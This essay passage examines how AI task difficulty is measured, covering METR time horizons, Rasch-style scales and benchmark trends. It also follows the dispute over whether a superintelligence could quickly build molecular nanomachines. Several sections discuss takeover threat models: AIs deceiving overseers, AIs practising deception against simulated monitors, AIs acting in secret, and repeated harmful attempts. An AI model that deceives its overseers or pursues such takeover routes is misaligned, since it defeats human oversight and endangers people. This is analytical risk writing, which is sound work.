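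On average, though, tasks that take humans longer are harder for AIs. Fithian (2026) found this in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, where he re-analysed the results of 26 AIs on 228 METR tasks. METR's formula assumes that difficulty for an AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Fithian instead used item response theory with a flexible curve, and estimated the curve's shape from the data. It was close to a straight line for most task lengths but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a half-hour task was hardly harder for the AIs than a two-minute one. A model whose horizon goes from 3 to 30 minutes has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon goes from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both horizons have grown tenfold. Fithian's estimates also predicted held-out results better than the usual estimates did.

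The human times also have problems. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) points out that METR averages only the successful human attempts. If half the people gave up on a task, the average time of the other half understates its difficulty, and accounting for the failures raises the models' horizons by 28–47%. If METR's timings were systematically off by as much as individual people differ from one another, the horizons would move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The horizons' growth rate hardly changed in any of these analyses.

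It also matters which people METR times. They are professionals with about five years' experience on average, but they are new to the project, like a freelancer on the first day. METR says its times probably overstate what an expert would need. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, calls the group exceedingly small and biased, and thinks the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers. This is the reference group problem again. Von Kriegstein's average adult would take years to do most of METR's tasks, because she would first have to learn to program. Someone who knew the code well might finish in a tenth of the freelancer's time.

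### Outside the test

METR's tasks also differ from most work in that a program can mark them, they involve no other people, and mistakes seldom have lasting consequences. Companies have begun to publish agents' success rates on the companies' own work, which is messier. The November 2026 edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October the company's agents succeeded at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and at 35% of those that would take four to eight. Success rates varied more with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 35% for launching them and 25% for writing code for the systems that run finished models.

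On Rasch's scale, doubling the length of a task made it about half a unit harder. The agents succeeded most often at monitoring and least often at writing that code, and the two were 2.4 units apart. That difference lowered their success about as much as making a task nearly forty times longer would. Part of it may arise because monitoring tasks are shorter on average.

Naam, the technologist who argued that designing a mind gets harder as minds get better, thinks such figures discredit the benchmark. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* he calculates an 80% horizon for real work of about nine minutes at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after allowing for ambiguous or unsolvable tasks that OpenAI's researchers gave the AI. Estimates based on METR's benchmark were 41 and 33 times higher, respectively. But Naam mentions that an expert in a field may do a benchmark task up to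 ten times faster than the people METR timed. If the companies' estimates assume such experts, their speed could account for up to a factor of ten, leaving as little as a factor of three or four to be explained by the messiness of real work. METR warns that its tasks are much cleaner than most jobs and that models do worse on messier tasks.

The newest models look weakest at tasks that require judgment. METR's November update included open-ended tasks, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) relays two of the results, as reported by MIT Technology Review. METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own office, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real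 work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The six included the two models at the top of Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. A model can therefore lead on a general scale and still not reliably do an ordinary employee's daily work.

### Eighteen scales instead of one

Several ratings might describe a task's difficulty better than one number. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2025) wrote instructions for rating a task's demands on 18 scales. Most of the scales cover an ability or a kind of knowledge, such as logical reasoning, spatial reasoning, natural science, or understanding other minds. According to *Scales++* (2025), the language model GPT-4o reads each question and rates it from 0 to 5 on each scale. Talking a guard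 into opening a door would presumably get a high rating for understanding other minds and a low one for quantitative reasoning.

Zhou and colleagues rated questions from 63 kinds of task in this way and compared the ratings with the results of 15 language models. A model's ability on a scale is roughly the level of demand at which its success rate falls to half. This gives each model a profile across the scales, since a system could have high ability with numbers and none with people. The ratings also helped to predict whether a model would get a particular question right, even on benchmarks not used to fit the predictor. People discussing superintelligence argue about success on untried tasks, and these results are some evidence that we can predict it from a description of the task, at least for familiar kinds of models and questions.

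Zhou and colleagues say their levels are not specific to any population and do not saturate. In Rasch's model, an ability has meaning only relative to the other agents and tasks in the analysis, whereas a question rated 4 stays at 4 however many new models can answer it. This advantage makes the scales a measure of agent-neutral difficulty. But if an agent answers every question rated 5, its success doesn't fall to half at any level, so the test again gives only a lower bound on its ability. To go higher, somebody has to write harder questions and recognise how hard they are. A person or a language model can rate a task only by the method they have in mind. For example, a builder in the 11th century would have rated the difficulty of cooling a house by how far someone had to carry the water.

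### An agent stronger than any tested

Chess shows that a scale can go well beyond human ability. Chess ratings use the same kind of formula as Rasch's, with the opponent's strength in place of the task's difficulty. Komodo's lead of 476 points over Carlsen is about 2.7 units on Rasch's scale. Programs that beat every human still lose to better programs, so testers can rank them against one another without human players, as long as each program is close enough in strength to the next to beat it sometimes. The same method could work for other contests, such as hiding a plan from an overseer, if the experimenters have both deceivers and overseers at many levels. The method can't rate a program that nobody has built, and it doesn't help with tasks that have no opponent, such as designing a machine.

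Human completion time is harder to use as a measure of difficulty for very long tasks. METR had no measured times for most of its tasks of eight hours or more, and no human time exists for a task that nobody has completed. For a large project, we could add up everyone's hours, which would give several hundred thousand years of work for the Manhattan Project. But METR's rule about splitting a job among many people would exclude much of that work, and nobody knows how long the part that can't be split would take one person.

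The scales are still useful for an agent only a little stronger than those already tested. If the best current model solves half of the tasks at some level and the next model is one unit better, the next model should solve about 73% of them, and experimenters can soon check this. The forecast gets worse as the gap grows, because it assumes that the curve keeps its shape and that the agent's various abilities grow together. The results from OpenAI and Epoch AI give little reason to expect abilities to grow together.

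Like MIRI's nation of scientists, the abilities of today's models are at best a lower bound on what an agent far beyond the tests could do. We cannot use tests of today's models to predict how such an agent would do at a task that all of those models fail. Two future agents could both get a perfect score on every test METR has, even though one might design a working fusion power station in an afternoon and the other might never manage it.

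## How long a task stays hard after the first success

The first AI that can talk a stubborn guard into opening a door might succeed with one guard in twenty, after weeks of preparation. Some writers expect AI to succeed with nearly every guard soon afterwards. MIRI writes that "as soon as AI can do X at all (or very soon afterwards)", AI is vastly better at X than any human. MIRI thinks this pattern is so common that it barely needs mentioning, and that it would be incredibly strange if it did not hold for novel science and engineering. It therefore expects a superintelligence to gain a decisive advantage over humanity very quickly.

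A task is hard but possible from an agent's first success until the agent can do it reliably and with little effort. If AIs spend years able to deceive their overseers only occasionally, the overseers will probably catch some attempts and can improve their methods. If that period lasts a few weeks, the overseers may notice nothing until deception is trivial.

### The dispute over MIRI's sentence

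When MIRI posted its essay on LessWrong, a commenter replied that the sentence was false for Go, chess, mathematics, essays, computer code, recognising dogs in photographs and shopping online. The commenter said it was mostly true of Go only if playing "at all" meant beating one of the top thousand professionals.

Another commenter agreed that the wording was hyperbolic but defended the idea behind it, that skilled humans are far below the best possible performance. The commenter also argued that the pattern holds for narrow tasks. Suppose a job requires labeling photographs with less than 10% error, which skilled people can do. The best program of 2012 got about 15% wrong, so it could not do the job. A few years later programs could, and they were immediately the better choice because they were also faster and cheaper and never got tired.

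This argument shortens the interval by moving its starting point. By the same reasoning, we could say that a chess program that beats the champion one time in three can't yet play champion-level chess "at all". Moving the starting point is reasonable when a job has a minimum standard, but an AI that deceives its overseers one time in three has already done something dangerous.

The defender suggested the weaker claim that once AIs can compete with human professionals at a task, humans "usually cease to be able to compete within just a handful of years". The first commenter thought this was reasonable. A third commenter pointed out that it would complicate the argument for AI takeover. If AIs that are roughly as good as people at software and research exist for several years before much stronger ones, people will have had a warning and could study the weaker AIs, use them for safety research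 and enlist them to guard against the stronger ones. This commenter thought a three-year window would make takeover about a third as likely.

Others thought the window would change little. One compared AI to a dragon growing up in a city. However slowly it grows, its keepers have to rely on what they learned from a baby dragon when they first face one that can burn the city down. The third commenter replied that a difference between two situations matters only if it is relevant, since a machine built in America usually works in Australia. A long window would at least let people see what the AIs can do, even if it left them unsure how stronger AIs would behave.

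### Crossing the human range

Yudkowsky's older argument for expecting AI to overtake people quickly is that a village idiot and Einstein are very close together on a scale of intelligence that includes mice, so an AI that improves steadily would pass one soon after the other. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) contrasts this with Grace's finding that in many fields, computers took decades to get from mediocre human performance to genius level.

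AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* discusses why the similarity of human brains, compared with the brains of other animals, might not show that an engineer could get from the idiot to Einstein with a few small changes. Breaking one random part of a machine can make it much worse, even if the machine was hard to design. If harmful mutations cause much of the variation in human intelligence, we would see large differences between similar brains however hard it was to improve on them.

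AI Impacts has also measured how long machines took to cross the human range at particular tasks.

| Task | Start | End | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draughts | Beats novices, about 1956 | Level with the world champion, 1994 | About 38 |
| Chess | Beginner, 1957 | Above the highest human rating, 2006 | About 49 |
| Go | Beginner, before 1987 | Best human, 2017 | More than 30 |
| StarCraft (a video game) | Beats new players, 1998 | Beats a strong professional, 2018 | About 20 |
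| Detecting eye disease | Near expert, 1996 | Expert, 2016 | About 20 |
| Labelling photographs | Untrained person, 2012 | Trained person, 2015 | 3 |

Many of these dates are uncertain. The starting date in AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) comes from a graph whose sources AI Impacts could not find. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) relies on informed guesses about the early programs, which did not play in tournaments. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) starts from a program that the computer scientist Arthur Samuel demonstrated in 1956, and infers its strength partly from a report that IBM's share price rose after shareholders saw it play. Korzekwa (2020) labels the end of the StarCraft interval "superhuman", but the program had beaten a player who ranked about 13th.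 Still, errors of a few years would not reduce intervals of decades to months.

In the medical case, the answer depends heavily on how expert performance is defined. Johnson's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* compares programs that look for damage from diabetes in photographs of the eye. The first, in 1996, found 88% of the diseased eyes and correctly cleared 84% of the healthy ones. Ophthalmologists averaged 82% and 95%, so the program was already better at finding disease but raised more false alarms. Google's 2016 program scored 97.5% and 93.4%, which still meant slightly more false alarms than the average doctor. Johnson says that crossing the human range took about ten years, although these two programs are twenty years apart.

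AI improved quickly at classifying photographs, but only after it reached the level of an untrained person. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) finds that reaching that level took more than 14 years. On the quiz show Jeopardy!, AI took two or three years to go from the level of a weaker champion to beating the best, and AI Impacts guesses that crossing the whole human range took at least a decade. It also warns that most of its examples are board games and may not be typical. According to *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, researchers test some programs only against experts, so nobody knows when AI passed beginners at those tasks.

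MIRI prefers a different measurement. It notes that DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero began training with no knowledge of Go and was far better than any human three days later. *How Broad is the Human Cognitive Spectrum?* excludes such examples because other programs had reached a low human level decades earlier. Excluding them seems right if we want to know how long people will live with AIs that can do a task only badly. But the thread adds that the leap may be more relevant to forecasting, and it does show how fast a program can improve once researchers have the right method. If they can apply the same method to a new task, the interval for that task might be days.

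The number of years that progress takes also depends on how hard people are trying. One commenter on MIRI's essay suggested that if strong Go programs had been worth a lot of money, companies would have built them earlier, and the last stage of progress would have taken longer.

### Beating the champion once and beating him every time

We should pick one task and measure the time from the first success to reliable success. The time it takes to cross the human range is a slightly different interval, because playing like a beginner and playing like a champion are different tasks. A program that lost to every master in 1970 had not yet beaten the world champion once, so the interval for that task had not started.

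Beating the best human at chess stayed hard for at least ten years after a program first did it, and perhaps for twenty. Deep Blue first won a game against Kasparov in 1996. Ten years later, a program called Rybka was rated 2902, which was 51 points above Kasparov's rating. The rating formula predicts that a player with this lead will score about 57%, counting a draw as half a win. In 2020 the best program was rated 3558, which was 676 points above the highest rating any human had reached and gave a predicted score of 98%. These figures are rough because people and programs get their ratings in different competitions.

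In Go the same task took about a year. In October 2015 AlphaGo became the first program to beat a professional in an even game, against the European champion, Fan Hui. In March 2016 it won four games out of five against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, and by early 2017 it was beating leading professionals every time. MIRI's claim about Go is therefore roughly correct for professional play, but it leaves out the years from 2011 in which programs were about as good as strong amateurs and some players already practised against them.

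The weaker wording also fits Go, photographs and Jeopardy!, but not chess. A computer first beat a grandmaster in a tournament in 1988, but computers did not pass the top human rating until 2006.

Driving also stayed hard for years after the first success. In 2005, five driverless vehicles completed a 132-mile desert course in a race organised by the US defence research agency DARPA. Waymo did not open a service without safety drivers to the general public until 2020, and then only in part of the Phoenix area. A chess program can be superb even if it blunders once in a thousand games, but engineers had to keep working on driving long after their cars could usually complete a trip, because a car that crashes once in a thousand trips is unusable.

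### Better than any human and still not trivial

One contributor to LessWrong has argued that superhuman AI performance is usually more mundane than people often imagine. A superhuman juggling robot would keep a couple more balls in the air than a person can, and throw them a little higher and more accurately. A superhuman persuader might only choose its words a bit more carefully and make better use of what it knows about the listener.

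If so, AIs may pass the best humans sooner than people expect, since no great breakthrough is needed. But being slightly better than people doesn't make a task trivial. The program that overtook a trained person at labelling photographs in 2015 still got 4.5% of them wrong with five guesses at each, compared with 5.1% for the person. Similarly, a persuader slightly better than the best human might still fail with most guards.

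The advantage may also disappear if the conditions change. Second Thoughts' *Intermediate Superintelligence* says that the best chess program could not beat the human champion if it had to start without its queen. It also suggests that computers' advantage may shrink as tasks become more complex and open-ended, because computers are astronomically better than people at multiplication but only clearly better at chess. That pattern may only reflect which tasks programmers tackled first, and Second Thoughts says it is too soon to tell.

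### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

AI has improved much faster on recent tests than it did at chess. FrontierMath Tier 4 is Epoch AI's set of research-level mathematics problems. The best AI solved about 5% of them in July 2025 and 48% by May 2026. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version of the set. It then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

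ARC-AGI-3 is a test made up of puzzle games that come without instructions, all of which people can solve. An AI's score depends on how efficiently it plays as well as on whether it solves the games. The best AI scored 0.50% in March 2026, 30% in July and 62.7% in September, according to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test.

Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of about 2,500 expert questions in many subjects, rose more slowly at first. The best models scored below 10% when the exam appeared in January 2025. Ten months later, Google reported 37.5% for Gemini 3 Pro. Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4 rose from 5% to 48% in the same length of time.

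Part of these gains came from changes to the tests. Epoch's corrections in June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, and Tier 4 shrank from 50 problems to 43. An AI that solves a problem correctly gets no credit if the answer key is wrong, so the old scores may have been too low. FutureHouse, a research organisation, estimated in 2025 that published evidence contradicted about 29% of the chemistry and biology answers it checked in Humanity's Last Exam.

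The games were either fairly hard or close to trivial for GPT-6 Astra, depending on the harness, the software that connects a model to the games. The ARC Prize Foundation tested the model twice on the day of its release. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's memory.

We can't tell from a rising score how long any single problem stayed hard, because the score is an average. A model that scores 48% might solve every problem about half the time, or it might solve about half of them every time and the rest never. METR's results for GPT-5 were closer to the second pattern. Under that pattern, each problem could go from impossible to trivial with a single new model, even while the average climbed for more than a year. To measure how long a problem stays hard after the first success, testers would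 have to run each new model on it many times and record the cost.

The choice of tests also makes progress look faster than it is for tasks in general. People who write a new benchmark look for problems that current AIs fail and that a computer can mark. Companies can then train their models on similar problems, because a computer can mark those as well. Nobody has a comparable series of scores for negotiating a peace treaty or running a hospital.

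An AI that scores high on the right kind of task may still do poorly at real work. When clinics in Thailand tried Google's program for detecting eye disease, it rejected about a fifth of the photographs. Nurses had taken many of them in poor light, and the program had been trained on clear ones. FrontierMath likewise uses well-defined questions with definite answers, whereas a mathematician also has to decide which questions are worth asking, and may spend months on one that turns out to have no useful answer.

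### Why the interval varies

Second Thoughts uses an old puzzle to explain how a task can suddenly become easy. Two cyclists start 20 miles apart and ride towards each other, each at 10 miles an hour, while a fly travels back and forth between them at 15 miles an hour until they meet. The puzzle is to find how far the fly travels. This can be done by adding up infinitely many shorter and shorter trips, but someone who notices that the cyclists meet after an hour can answer at once that the fly covers 15 miles. A small improvement in ability can be enough to find the short method, and in a large project such improvements multiply. A plan with half as many steps, each taking half as long, needs a quarter of the time.

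Second Thoughts nevertheless predicts that AI will take years, if not decades, to go from slightly better than people at most work to far better. Different tasks become feasible at different times, and much research has to wait for experiments or computing power. Both views can be true, since each task could become easy quickly while the whole set takes decades.

By a rough estimate from Rasch's formula, an agent's ability has to rise by about six units for its success rate to go from 5% to 95%. If its ability at the task rises by one unit a year, the task stays hard but possible for about six years. A new method that adds six units at once would eliminate that period. An agent needs about four more units to reach a 99.9% success rate, and driving requires at least that rate.

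The interval therefore differs by task, and we can't predict it from the first success alone. It is likely to be short when AIs can practise the task cheaply, a computer can mark the attempts and companies are investing heavily, as with Go after 2014 and mathematics in 2026. It is likely to be longer when each attempt needs a slow experiment, when mistakes do serious harm or when nobody can easily tell a good result from a bad one. An AI might practise deceiving simulated overseers millions of times in training, so the interval for deceiving real overseers could be short if they behave like the simulated ones.

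## The dispute over nanotechnology

People have argued since the 1980s about whether anyone could build molecular machines that copy themselves. The engineer Eric Drexler proposed factories the size of molecules, with arms and gears that would assemble materials a few atoms at a time. If each factory could build another, their number would keep doubling and soon reach billions. Physicists and chemists have tested parts of this idea with calculations and experiments, so we have more evidence than in the case of the prison guard. They still disagree about whether a superintelligence would find the task easy.

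### How easy Yudkowsky says it is

In his 2022 post *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky claims that an AI with sufficiently high cognitive powers and some way to affect the outside world "will not find it difficult" to become overwhelmingly powerful without human infrastructure. In his example, an AI gets people to make a crude molecular factory out of proteins. The factory builds tougher machines, which he calls "diamondoid bacteria", and these spread around the world and kill everyone at the same moment.

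Yudkowsky's phrase "will not find it difficult" comes close to calling something trivial, but it refers to gaining power by one route or another. He makes a weaker claim about nanotechnological machines, that earlier analysis shows them to be physically attainable. Saying that he called nanotechnology trivial confuses the two claims.

The word "sufficiently" also makes the claim hard to test, because any AI that struggled could be said to lack sufficient power. Yudkowsky is more definite about how an AI would build nanotechnology in practice. He says a million failed attempts would cost too much, so the AI would have to apply what it had learned from other problems.

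### Ten months with a diamond

titotal (2023), in *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots*, looked into how far the research had got. titotal is a pseudonymous physicist who simulates materials at this scale. In the early 2000s a group around Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle set out to build Drexler's factory in four stages. They would place atoms on a diamond surface mechanically, then build complex structures, then do so in bulk, and finally make a factory that could copy itself. They hoped to finish the first three stages by 2023, but never finished the first.

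As far as titotal could find, all of the group's publications were theoretical. In one paper they simulated a tool that places two carbon atoms on a diamond surface. Releasing the atoms is difficult because a tool this small has to form a bond with whatever it carries, as if a bricklayer had to glue each brick to his hand, glue it to the wall and then rip his hand away. In the simulation, the better of two versions released the atoms only one time in five. A later paper reported success every time in a more advanced simulation. titotal found this hard to believe, although a reader suggested a physical effect that might explain it.

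Only one experimental team joined the project. Philip Moriarty's group at the University of Nottingham started work on diamond in 2008 and gave up after ten months with a few blurry images of the surface. Whenever the tip of their microscope lost its shape, they had to move it to a metal sample, repair it and move it back. Without clear images of diamond, nobody could tell whether an attempt to place atoms on it had worked. The group switched to silicon, on which tips are much easier to repair, and operated a tiny mechanical switch.

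titotal doubts that AI would speed this up as much as people expect. The equations that govern electrons are too hard to solve exactly, so physicists approximate, and a high-quality simulation can still take weeks on a supercomputer. Experiments are slow because people have to order parts, prepare samples and work out what went wrong last time. A program can play a hundred thousand games of Go in a minute, but no laboratory can run trials at that rate. titotal guesses that Drexler's factories are at least 60 years away at the current rate of research, if they are possible at all.

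The 60-year estimate is weak evidence about a superintelligence. titotal found hardly any publications on the subject after 2013, so the estimate is for a field with few researchers, and most of the 60 years might pass without anyone thinking about the problem or running a trial. titotal also limited most of the discussion of AI to the next decade or so and assumed that AI would not rapidly improve itself. Moriarty's ten months are better evidence, though only about people working on diamond. Supporters of the idea have also predicted dates poorly. In 1999, Yudkowsky guessed that molecular nanotechnology would arrive by 2010.

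### Hard for people or hard for anyone

titotal's post also appeared on LessWrong, where a user called Veedrac objected that it barely touched on whether a superintelligence could do the task. In the discussion of *diamondoid bacteria nanobots* there, another commenter asked what could count as evidence against a superintelligence doing something, apart from the physical difficulties of doing it. Veedrac answered that physical difficulties could count if they ruled out large parts of the space of possible solutions. Someone might show, for example, that the necessary chemical bonds take more energy to form than such a small machine could store. Veedrac thought that a proof that the task required an intractable calculation might count as well.

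Veedrac's position is falsifiable, since it comes with a list of what would refute it. But the list includes only evidence that the task is out of reach, not evidence that it is possible but would take a superintelligence twenty years. Veedrac accepts that a superintelligence might fail at some tasks that are possible in practice, but doubts that anyone could say in advance which ones. If so, it is also hard to be sure that nanotechnology is not one of them, and anyone who calls it trivial has to be sure of that. Veedrac, however, claimed only that titotal's arguments didn't show that a superintelligence would fail.

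Drexler had defended himself in a similar way twenty years earlier. Richard Smalley, a Nobel-winning chemist, argued that a machine could not have fingers small enough to place single atoms. Drexler replied in the *Drexler Smalley Debate* that nobody had proposed such fingers. This is a fair answer to Smalley, because refuting one design does not rule out the others, but it is not evidence that any of them would work.

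Veedrac's longest exchange was with a commenter who ran a company trying to build machines like Drexler's. The commenter thought the machines were possible but argued that no AI could get them right in one attempt without new experiments. The machines would depend on weak attractions between molecules, the commenter said, which the most widely used approximation leaves out, and more accurate methods need too much computing for anything the size of a useful part. Veedrac replied that people had said similar things about protein folding. The commenter answered that protein-folding programs can learn from hundreds of thousands of structures measured in laboratories, but no such measurements exist for machines that haven't been built. An AI might invent a fast approximation, the commenter said, but without measurements it couldn't tell where the approximation went wrong.

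Veedrac suggested that a superintelligence could get around this by reading the existing data far more closely than people do, finding better shortcuts for its simulations, or working only with kinds of structure that follow simpler rules. It could also prepare a separate plan for each possibility that the data left open. The entrepreneur thought there was too little data for closer reading to yield much, and that human engineers were already good at narrowing a problem down.

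The diamond story partly supports Veedrac. In 2004, four years before his team began, Moriarty had warned that even the most basic of the proposed reactions was nearly impossible in practice, and that molecules often stuck to the tip permanently. An AI that took this warning seriously might have tried silicon first and saved the ten months. titotal suggests that with faster software, even the human theorists might have had time to study silicon and might have found something experimenters could use.

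Planning for every possibility is less promising. Ten open yes-or-no questions about the chemistry have 1,024 possible combinations of answers, and twenty have more than a million. An agent could avoid planning for each combination if it found one design that worked for all of them, but there may not be one.

The entrepreneur compared the AI to a team with a billion years to guess how many fingers someone is holding up behind their back. However long the team thinks, it doesn't have the information. The comparison is only partly fair, because a molecule's behaviour follows from equations that physicists already know, so an agent with enough computing power could in principle calculate it. The comparison fits laboratory work better, because nobody can work out from the equations for an ideal surface which impurities are in a particular sample, or whether the tip of the microscope has broken.

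A third commenter imagined 10,000 of the smartest scientists and engineers, with perfect memories and a billion years to think. They could run effectively no experiments and use at most 10³⁰ computing steps. The commenter gave them about a 40% chance of succeeding, while the entrepreneur gave them none. The entrepreneur also said that this much computing would take the largest supercomputer 30,000 years, and the commenter agreed that an AI acting in secret might have far less available.

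The 40% is the commenter's level of confidence, not a success rate. If existing data determine a working design, a billion years might be plenty of time to find it, but if they don't, the team would fail every time.

### A million superintelligences and a nation

On the Effective Altruism Forum, Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, told titotal that the relevant question was whether a million superintelligences could work out nanotechnology within a few years. Kokotajlo guessed the chance was about 50%, and titotal guessed the superintelligences couldn't do it. Kokotajlo said he had made his number up and that, as far as he could tell, titotal had done the same.

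Kokotajlo and titotal both thought that a galaxy full of superintelligences with a million years to spend would almost certainly succeed in building the machines, provided they were possible at all. Both were at least 95% confident that some self-replicating machine more impressive than a bacterium was possible, although titotal had no idea how impressive it could get. They differed sharply on whether machines made of diamond-like material were possible. Kokotajlo put the probability at 80%, while titotal put it somewhere between 0 and 10%.

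Their main disagreement was about laboratories. titotal, who pictured AIs working in secret, argued that experiments run by people would go at human speed, and that people would first have to build any automated laboratory, which would probably take more than a few years. Kokotajlo replied that he had not assumed secrecy, and that a million superintelligences with an obedient nation of human servants might build one in a year or two. They were partly discussing different tasks, since an AI that has to hide can't order equipment as freely as one that runs a country. titotal also doubted that a million superintelligences would cooperate and that everyone in such a nation would keep quiet about the plan. Kokotajlo put off answering the second doubt.

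Even if Kokotajlo is right, the task is hard but possible for the AIs he describes, not trivial in the working sense. They would need the labour of a nation and perhaps several years, and he thought that if it took ten years, they would probably have better ways to take over the world.

Kokotajlo also said that titotal's reasoning would have failed in 1600, when nobody could see how to build a flying machine. titotal answered that someone who had said in 1600 that flying machines were at least a hundred years off would have been right. Kokotajlo replied that someone judging by the pace of progress then would have said thousands of years. His reply is a good reason not to apply titotal's 60-year figure to a world full of superintelligences. But flying machines come to mind because they worked, and titotal pointed out that for every such success there are a hundred great ideas that proved impractical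 or too expensive.

### If thinking were free

Suppose a project takes ten years, and people spend 90% of that time thinking and 10% waiting for equipment and experiments. If thinking becomes free, one year remains. In general, if thinking takes a share f of a project of T years, and an agent thinks s times faster than people do, the project takes

T × (1 − f) + T × f / s

For MIRI's nation of scientists, the second term is only about eight hours, so a still faster mind would save almost nothing.

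The answer depends heavily on f, which nobody has measured for nanotechnology. If people spend 99% of the ten years thinking, about five weeks remain. If they spend 10% thinking, nine years remain. Moriarty's ten months may have been closer to the second case, because his team spent so much of their time repairing tips and preparing surfaces.

More thought would shorten some parts of the work much more than others.

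| Part of the work | What more thought could save | What sets the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a material and a design | Nearly all of the time | Facts that nobody has measured |
| Simulation | Better methods and fewer runs | The computers available |
| Preparing samples | Samples of unsuitable materials | How long each one takes to heat, cool or react |
| Trials | Trials with predictable results | Each trial that has to wait for the one before |
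| Building a laboratory | Mistakes in the plan | Manufacture and delivery of parts |

MIRI's reply, that a good thinker plans so as to need fewer tests, applies to the year that remains. Suppose the year consists of twelve month-long tests, each depending on the result of the one before. An agent that planned well enough to need only three would finish in three months. If it still needed all twelve, but half of them didn't depend on the others, it could run those alongside the rest and finish in six. It could finish in less than a month only if it needed no tests at all, and the entrepreneur rejected the claim that it could do without them.

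MIRI uses the example of space probes, whose designers can rely on simulation because they know the laws of motion very precisely and can test most parts on the ground. The dispute is over whether anyone can rely on simulations of molecular machines. An AI might therefore need many trials at first to learn which of its simulations to trust, and far fewer afterwards.

Supply-chain delays are harder to avoid by planning. An agent may know which microscope it needs and still have to wait for a factory to make it, and the factory may itself be waiting for parts. The agent could design a simpler instrument from parts already in stock, or pay for priority. A commenter in the LessWrong thread on *diamondoid bacteria nanobots* pointed out that weeks or even months are not long for a patient AI, though over several years it might have to compete with other AIs. Under the working sense of "trivial",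 a delay matters only if it leaves the agent worse off. A three-month delay might do almost no harm to an AI that nobody suspects, but a great deal to one whose developers plan to replace it next month.

### When a proposed method fails

People in the same thread argued about whether the trouble with diamond should make anyone less worried about AI. One commenter offered an analogy in which Alice says a ship will sink because its boilers are about to explode. When an expert shows that the boilers are sound, Alice replies that the ship will sink anyway because it will hit a sandbar. Alice may be right, but the commenter thought her listeners should now be a little less confident that the ship will sink. Another commenter objected that the real prediction was that a saboteur would sink the ship, and that the boilers were only an example of the many methods a saboteur could use.

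The more ways there are to do a task, the less confidence should fall when one of them fails. If a task can be done in three ways, each with an independent 30% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is about 66%. If one fails, that chance drops to 51%. With a hundred independent ways at 3% each, the chance is about 95%, and one failure hardly changes it. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) seems to have moved away from relying on any one method. A forum commenter praised Yudkowsky for dropping exotic nanotechnology as a primary threat in the book, and suspected that a superintelligence would find a much better route than Drexler's.

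*If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right*, a forum post whose author claims little knowledge of physics, argues that the space of possible designs is so large that something with much the same practical effects as Drexler's machines is probably possible. But the calculation with a hundred ways assumes that they fail independently. If every design needs years of trials to get its first parts working, trying a hundred designs is no quicker than trying one. The size of the design space is therefore a better argument that some such machine is possible than that an AI could build it quickly.

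### Which disagreements are about words

Part of the dispute is about terminology. Chemists use "diamondoid" for a particular family of carbon molecules, while Drexler's followers use it for almost any strong, stiff material. In November 2023 Yudkowsky commented on the Effective Altruism Forum that he now mostly said "covalently bonded" bacteria instead, because "diamondoid" made people worry that nobody knows how to assemble diamond. The new term covers many more materials, which makes his claim easier to satisfy. A commenter called Muireall pointed out that this broader range could lose the advantage of diamond-like parts, which is that they are stiff enough to work with atomic precision. Machines made of softer materials would behave more like living cells, with steps that sometimes fail and a constant need for repair.

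"Trivial" and similar words cause a similar confusion. Yudkowsky says that a sufficiently powerful AI would not find it difficult to gain the upper hand, while titotal says that nanotechnology is decades away. Both could be right, because titotal is describing human research at its present pace. The two claims conflict only once someone specifies an agent, its starting equipment and a deadline. Kokotajlo did this, and he and titotal still disagreed, mostly about how fast anyone could build a laboratory and how many trials the work would need.

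Those are engineering questions, but two others are about chemistry. The first is whether stiff machines can assemble copies of themselves without sticking together, and the second is whether an approximation that works for known molecules also works for new ones. Experimenters could start on the second now by asking an AI to predict the results of surface experiments that nobody has run, running them, and checking how often the predictions hold for materials unlike any in its training data.

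## Why a hard task can still be dangerous

A million superintelligences that meant to use molecular machines against people would be dangerous even if building the machines took them several years. The expected harm from an agent depends on its chance of success per attempt, the number of attempts it makes and the size of the loss when one succeeds, so the risk can be serious even if each attempt is far from certain to succeed.

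### Fifty attempts at 5%

Suppose an agent succeeds at a harmful task on 5% of its attempts. On average it fails 19 times before its first success, so the task is hard but possible for it. If it makes 50 independent attempts, the chance that all of them fail is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, so the chance of at least one success is about 92%.

The expected loss depends on whether the harm can happen more than once. A fraudster who has a 5% chance of fooling each of 50 people, and takes $10,000 from each victim, can expect 2.5 victims and $25,000. Human extinction can happen only once, so if an agent made 50 independent attempts at it with the same 5% chance of success, the expected loss would be 92% of the total, because that is the chance that at least one attempt succeeds. An agent that found the task trivial would cause about the same expected loss with a single attempt. But the unreliable agent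 would probably fail many times first, and somebody might notice.

### When attempts fail together

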